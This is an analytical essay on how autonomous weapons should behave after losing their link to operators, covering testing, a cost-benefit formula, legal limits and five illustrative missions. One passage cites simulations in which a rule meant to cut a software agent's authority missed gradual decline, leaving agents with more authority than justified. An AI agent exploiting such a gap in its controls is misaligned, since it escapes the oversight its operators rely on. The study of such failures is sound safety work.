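To test lost-link behaviour, testers have to cut the link many times and at awkward moments. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon fails to follow its lost-link instructions less than once in every 1,000 lost links, they would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. They could run most of these trials in simulation, but a simulator will not reveal a loose connector or an antenna that the wing blocks in a turn. They should also cut the link and satellite navigation together, since jamming can block both at once.

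For weapons that gain and lose permissions, Oktenli wants testers to plot the permission state throughout an attack on the weapon's sensors and communications. They would check whether permissions shrink at the declared point, whether they return too early, whether intermittent interference makes them switch on and off repeatedly, and whether old evidence carries over after a software update. He says a Pentagon testing manual already calls for trials under electronic attack and for studying degraded states, but does not make the permission state a standard measurement.

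Testers should also let conditions worsen gradually. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of a rule that cuts an agent's authority at once and restores it slowly. The simulations involved software agents, not weapons. When conditions worsened abruptly, the rule cut authority immediately, sooner than a rule that cut and restored it equally slowly. When the same decline was spread over several steps, the first rule usually failed to react. In those runs, the agent kept more authority than its condition justified for about 16 to 19 of the 20 steps, compared with about 10 under the slower rule.

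This happened because the rule responded only to sudden drops, so a steady decline never triggered it. Oktenli's version should avoid this, because it removes a permission when a required condition fails, however gradually it fails. But a designer could easily build the flawed version by mistake, and a test that only switches a jammer on and off would not reveal the flaw.

A weapon's behaviour also has to be predictable to other people. Lost-link procedures for unmanned aircraft vary a good deal and are not standardised, according to Fern, Rorie and Shively's *UAS Contingency Management*. They asked 12 retired air traffic controllers to manage simulated traffic in busy Californian airspace while a drone lost its link. In different runs the drone turned for home after one minute, turned after eight, or kept to its planned route. The choice of behaviour made no significant difference to safety,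 efficiency or the controllers' workload. With only 12 controllers, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and the simulated drone always followed its instructions, unlike the Fire Scout. But the study suggests that trained people can cope with several different lost-link behaviours when the machine follows its instructions.

A weapon that never attacks after losing contact would pass every safety test described here, so testers also need to record how many legitimate attacks each rule prevents, as well as how many wrong ones. Without both counts, commanders will have no basis for choosing between a ten-second wait and a ten-minute one.

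Little of this evidence is public. Thurnher's advice to limit target, area and time has a track record, because weapons in service have used such limits for decades. Devitt's directives, Corbett's machine-readable intent and Oktenli's recovery rule are proposals, and no published trial appears to have tested any of them on a weapon. The simulation by Shihab and colleagues is the closest thing to a test of slow recovery, but its agents had no targets, enemy or link to an operator.

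## When is carrying on worth the risk?

Whoever writes a weapon's lost-link instructions has to weigh two kinds of loss. If the weapon carries on, it may hit the wrong thing or give away a secret. If it stops, the target may escape, and the enemy may learn that jamming is enough to stop the weapon. People who argue about these weapons often count only one kind of loss, so it helps to write down a simple calculation that includes both, even though nobody knows the right numbers to put in it.

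### The comparison

Carrying on is better than stopping if:

*pV* + *J* > *qH* + *cS*

- *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, and *V* is the value of success.
- *J* is the value that later missions would lose if the enemy learned that jamming stops the weapon.
- *q* is the added chance of serious unintended harm, and *H* is the cost of that harm.
- *c* is the added chance that the enemy learns protected information, and *S* is the cost of that.

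"Added" means compared with what would happen if the weapon stopped, so *c* can be negative if stopping means landing intact near the enemy.

Suppose *p* = 0.6, *V* = 10, *J* = 0, *H* = 100, *c* = 0.1 and *S* = 20. These numbers are invented. In open country, where *q* might be 0.02, the gain is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the loss is 0.02 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 4, so the weapon should carry on. The table changes one or two numbers at a time.

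| Situation | Gain | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country, *q* = 0.02 | 6 | 4 | Carry on |
| Near civilians, *q* = 0.06 | 6 | 8 | Stop |
| Near civilians, but *J* = 3 | 9 | 8 | Carry on, narrowly |
| Near civilians, *J* = 0, but *c* = −0.1 | 6 | 4 | Carry on |

The last row is misleading if the weapon has a better way to stop than landing next to the enemy, as it often does. If it could destroy itself over an empty field, *c* would be about zero and the two sides would tie at 6. A fair comparison is between carrying on and the best alternative.

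With *J* at zero and *c* at 0.1, carrying on stops being worth the risk when *q* reaches 4 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the true figure is lower, testers would need about 75 flights in a row without serious unintended harm. An army could afford that with cheap drones. But a weapon with a true figure of 2 percent, which is good enough to carry on, would have only about a 22 percent chance of passing this test. Testers also cannot try the weapon on a real, inhabited town.

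*J* is the easiest term to abuse, because a commander who badly wants to attack near civilians can always justify carrying on by picking a larger *J*. The best protection is to set it once for the whole campaign, before anyone is looking at a particular target. An enemy learns very little from one drone that turns back but a lot from fifty, so *J* should be calculated for the policy as a whole and then divided among the missions. If making jamming useless is worth 300 over a campaign of 100 missions, *J* is 3 for each. *J* is smaller if a jammed weapon can still do something useful, such as watching the target and reporting later.

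Expected loss also understates how much a rare disaster matters. A 2 percent chance of losing 100 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 2, but an army can absorb many small losses more easily than one huge one. Copies of a weapon share their faults, so fifty weapons with a 2 percent risk each might cause one tragedy on average over a year, or fifty within an hour. Scharre cites Charles Perrow's advice to weigh a system's potential for catastrophe against the cost of the alternatives, and to give up some systems entirely.

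### Has anyone measured the terms?

Little of the evidence on *p* comes from weapons that had lost contact. Ukraine's K-2 unit achieved its 81 percent hit rate with skilled pilots and a working connection. Advocates quote 70 to 80 percent for onboard guidance, but that figure has no clear source.

The 2024 Ukrainian test of ten quadcopters comes closer. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their own communications link near the heavily contested town of Chasiv Yar and then searched for targets. Reconnaissance afterwards found "a couple" of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. If each of those took one drone, three of the ten succeeded, which would make *p* about 0.3. That is half the figure in the worked example, and would change the open-country case from 6 against 4 to 3 against 4. But the claim comes from a drone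 developer. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and has a reason not to, because Ukraine's official position is that it does not field such weapons.

The same test gives no estimate of *q*. Later tests may not either, because weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, according to Small Wars Journal.

Expert guesses are a poor substitute. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman's inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The shuttle Columbia broke up fewer than 100 missions after Challenger, which suggests the engineers were closer. If two groups of officers disagreed that much about *q*, and *H* were 10,000, one group would put the expected harm at 100 and the other at 0.1.

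*H* and *S* are partly value judgments, so no test could settle them. In the open-country example, the answer changes if *H* is above 200 instead of 100. Two reasonable officers could easily differ by more than that over how heavily to weigh a bus full of civilians against a fuel truck.

It is also unclear how often the choice will come up. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the American military to presume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations. If he is right, *J* is larger than it first appears, because a weapon that aborts whenever it loses contact would rarely complete a mission. He also warns that authorities, testing and training lag behind the technology, which is a reason to expect a higher *q*. The sponsors of his report include Leidos and Primer AI, which sell technology to the military, though the report's call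 for more testing does not promote their products.

### What the law takes off the table

The commander should use this sum only to choose among lawful options. No value of *V* makes it lawful to attack civilians deliberately or to cause them excessive harm.

*J*, the benefit of discouraging future jamming, probably has no place in the legal test for excessive harm. The test counts only a concrete and direct military advantage, and *J* is spread over missions that may never happen. In the third row of the table, *J* was the only reason to carry on near civilians, and a commander could not safely rely on it. The test also differs from the sum because harm can exceed the gain without being "excessive", and because *H* includes harm to friendly troops, which the test leaves out.

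The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, points out that fully autonomous weapons in places where electronic links do not work would have to interpret the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement by themselves. If a commander has no good reason to think the software can do this for some type of attack, the weapon should not make that attack while out of contact, even if the expected benefits outweigh the risks.

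### Five cases

The table applies the comparison to five missions, again with invented numbers and with *J* set to zero. The numbers illustrate which term matters most in each case and are not estimates.

| Case | Gain, *pV* | Unintended harm, *qH* | Disclosure, *cS* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship defence against missiles | 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | 0 | Carry on |
| Strike on a target already chosen | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | −0.1 × 20 = −2 | Carry on |
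| Wide search for radars | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0 | Carry on, unless someone nearby can approve |
| Attack during covert reconnaissance | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | Hold fire |
| Armed patrol in a crisis | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 | 0 | Hold fire |

#### Ship defence against missiles

Carrying on is clearly worth the risk in this case, because stopping could lead to the loss of the ship and its crew. Even if *q* were ten times higher, the benefit of carrying on would still be seven times the harm.

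Ships' crews also rarely lose contact with their weapons, because they are close by and connected to them by wires. Scharre counted more than 30 countries with defences of this kind. He warns that if people supervised such a weapon remotely, a single hack could both start it firing and block the order to stop.

Even in defence, there is sometimes time to get a person's approval before firing. C-RAM, which protects American bases against rockets and mortars, tracks incoming rounds and marks off zones around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. A person checks each target and presses a button before the gun shoots. If that person lost contact, the gun would presumably hold fire and the mortar round would land. That may be acceptable at a base with a busy runway, because one mortar round usually does less damage than shooting down a transport aircraft would.

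#### A strike on a target already chosen

If a drone loses contact just after its operator has looked at the target, the chance of harm from finishing the strike is small, and the explosion protects the drone's secrets. Scharre sorts weapons into three groups by what they may do after losing contact. A "fail-safe" weapon, the most cautious kind, may attack only targets that people have already authorised, so it can still finish a strike, as homing missiles and torpedoes do. A "fail-dangerous" weapon may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" weapon may attack new targets as well.

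Whether carrying on is worth the risk becomes less certain as the operator's last observation of the target gets older. A sensible instruction would limit the age of that observation, perhaps to 30 seconds for a truck in traffic and several hours for an ammunition bunker in an empty valley. The limit for a bridge would be somewhere in between, because people move on and off it even though its location is fixed.

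#### A wide search for radars

Destroying an air-defence radar can open the way for a whole air attack, so *V* is high. Radars are also easier to recognise than trucks because few civilian objects transmit similar signals, although friendly radars do.

In this example, carrying on is better than stopping because the gain is 10 and the loss is 5, but there may be a third option. Scharre points out that capable armed forces can use short-range links that resist jamming if they send little data. A drone could send a single picture to a crewed aircraft nearby and wait for an answer. Suppose approval gets through for 70 percent of the attacks, and the crew's check cuts *q* to 0.01. The gain falls to 7 and the loss to 1, so asking gives a net gain of 6, compared with 5 for carrying on alone.

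If no aircraft is near enough, the drone should search alone only for a limited time. It might find most radars within reach in the first hour, while the risk of a wrong strike grows by 5 percentage points every hour. In the third hour, it would then add another 5 percentage points of risk and find almost no more radars.

#### Covert reconnaissance

A machine on a secret reconnaissance mission gains little by attacking. In the table, destroying a truck is worth 2 and keeping the mission secret is worth 20, so even a moderate chance of alerting the enemy outweighs the gain from destroying it. The exception is when the enemy has already found the soldiers the machine protects, as with the team on the ridge.

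Continuing to watch after losing contact is usually easier to justify than continuing to attack. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a war game about long-range autonomous submarine drones in a conflict over Taiwan. The drones showed promise for surveillance before the fighting began, but they were vulnerable in the shallow, narrow waters of the Taiwan Strait. This suggests that continuing to watch has decent value, but that the enemy is more likely to find the drone close to shore. These are informed guesses about *V* and *c*, not measurements, because a war game reflects the judgment of its designers and players.

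Scharre thinks that an unattended vehicle out of contact may need some automatic protection against tampering, but that non-lethal measures would be most appropriate. For a surveillance vehicle, erasing its memory would usually be more useful than shooting the person who finds it.

#### An armed patrol in a crisis

The last case is the most dangerous, even if the weapon works perfectly. Scharre distinguishes munitions from drones that can return. A munition such as the Harpy cannot return, so nobody sends it on patrol, and launching one is already a decision to use force. A reusable drone can patrol for weeks before any fighting starts. If it is also allowed to choose its own targets, its owner has delegated to it part of the decision about whether to start a war.

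A government might have understandable reasons for letting an armed drone carry on after it loses contact. The drone puts no pilot at risk, can react quickly to an attack, and can defend itself if someone jams its link. But it might then fire on a warship that would be a lawful target in wartime, while the government is still trying to avoid a war. Better target recognition would not prevent this, because the drone would have identified the warship correctly.

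With *H* at 10,000, carrying on makes sense only if the chance of an unwanted attack is below 0.06 percent, or about 1 in 1,700. To be confident that the chance is that low, testers would need about 5,000 realistic crisis encounters without a mistake, and there have been fewer than 5,000 crises to draw on. The answer would change only if *J* exceeded 94.

Even self-defence is risky for a drone that has lost contact, though Scharre thinks letting it use limited force to protect itself might be justified. Aircraft harass each other in peacetime without meaning to start a fight. CNAS (2024) discusses a Russian fighter that dumped fuel and flew in front of an uncrewed aircraft, which would have broken an American-Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the aircraft had carried a crew. Software might class such a manoeuvre as an attack and fire the first shot of a war to save a replaceable machine,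 so in a crisis it would be better to lose the drone.

*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) describes a war game at RAND, an American research organisation. The players representing the United States and Japan linked their air defences and made them fully autonomous to show China that they were serious. When North Korea unexpectedly fired a missile over Japan, the defences reasonably engaged the missile, but they also fired back at North Korea, and the crisis got worse. The players had chosen full autonomy, not lost contact with the defences, but the game is still a good reason to give a weapon separate permissions for stopping a missile and for attacking whoever launched it.

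Konaev and colleagues report that some scholars expect automatic retaliation to deter an enemy, because the enemy knows that nobody will lose their nerve. This works only if the enemy believes the retaliation is automatic. The same weapon can often run in several modes, and an opponent has no reliable way to tell which one is on. A government could therefore take on all the risk of an automatic response and get little of the deterrence.

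Once two sides' machines start reacting to each other, nobody can call a halt. Scharre compares this with stock exchanges, which have "circuit breakers" that stop trading when prices fall too fast. More than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Armies have no exchange to step in, so each has to build its own circuit breakers. A simple example is a patrol drone that disengages when it loses contact with its operators.

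Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a tabletop war game about uncrewed vehicles and China, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols for these vehicles even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated, because they thought this was the best way to reduce the risk of accidents and unwanted escalation.

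The evidence for fast, machine-driven escalation is still thin. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* sets out the common argument that the speed of autonomous weapons could lead to "flash wars", but nobody has yet seen one. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries through a border crisis. Earlier studies had led League and Dawson to expect escalation, and they were surprised when the two sides at first avoided war. The AI players were making decisions for whole governments, so the result is weak evidence about how a patrol drone with a jammed radio would behave. It mainly suggests that people should be less sure of their guesses about *q*.

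### Three positions on how much to allow

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, is the most favourable to these weapons. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that they will hit more accurately and misidentify fewer targets because software does not get tired, hungry or frightened. He also argues that finding and attacking targets faster can end a war sooner, which he thinks would save lives on both sides. He opposes bans because he does not expect Russia or China to obey them, and he thinks a strong deterrent is a better way to prevent a war. He therefore expects a higher *p*, a lower *q*, and a large disadvantage for any country that holds back.

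His best example comes from the operation he commanded to enforce a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Iraqi forces put air-defence weapons next to legally protected sites, so he had his aircraft drop bombs with no explosive in them, which could destroy a weapon without wrecking the building beside it. This is a good way to reduce *H*, but people chose those targets, so the example supports accurate weapons more than weapons that choose their own targets.

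Deptula also argues that drones can stay over an area for longer than crewed aircraft and so take more time to be sure of a target. The extra time helps a drone identify a truck, but the longer it circles out of contact, the more likely its orders are to be out of date. His claim that these weapons cannot be indiscriminate, because by definition they "can select targets", is even weaker, since a weapon can select the wrong targets. He does accept that designers should build in control measures and suitable levels of human oversight. He also sees a real risk of an arms race or an unstable crisis, and proposes confidence-building measures to manage it.

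Scharre would keep a person involved wherever communications allow it. He separates three jobs that a human operator does today: making the weapon work, judging whether an attack is right, and stepping in when something goes wrong. He expects machines to take over much of the first job and do it better. The other two are much harder to automate, and the operator can do neither once the link is lost. Since some failures are inevitable over enough years of use, he thinks the military need for an autonomous weapon "must be quite high" to justify it. He sees that need in missile defence and perhaps in limited self-defence. He doubts it for weapons that search for new targets, especially those that hunt people.

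This position is closest to what the five cases suggest, but it dates from 2016. Scharre relied partly on jam-resistant links to a crewed vehicle nearby, and an army that builds thousands of cheap drones may be unable to afford such links or to put people that close. He partly allows for this by saying that a country whose survival is at stake may quite logically take bigger risks. *V* may be larger for Ukraine than for an American commander considering the same truck, but *H* is no smaller for the people beside it.

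Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to set a legal minimum instead of leaving the balance to the Pentagon. ARI accepts that lost communications are the strongest case for autonomy, but thinks autonomy is also most dangerous then, because the software is most likely to encounter something unfamiliar when nobody can step in. Its proposed five-second minimum would make human approval the default, and commanders who waived it would have to notify Congress.

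The five-second figure is based on research into how quickly people make sense of a situation. According to ARI, people understand very little in under three seconds, and extra time helps until about seven. Part of that research is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who were doing a familiar task and were not under fire.

When a weapon has lost contact, no human can use the five seconds. Under the proposal, it could presumably still finish a strike that someone had already approved, but it would need a waiver to find new targets. This is a sensible place to put the burden of proof. But if most future battles involve heavy jamming, as Daniels expects, commanders may ask for waivers so often that they become routine.

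Another of ARI's proposals might do more to improve the decision. Before the Pentagon signed a contract, the supplier would have to document what data it trained the software on, how the software is known to fail, and which missions it is unfit for. Commanders would still have to argue about *H*, but they would have a better basis than guesswork for estimating *q*.
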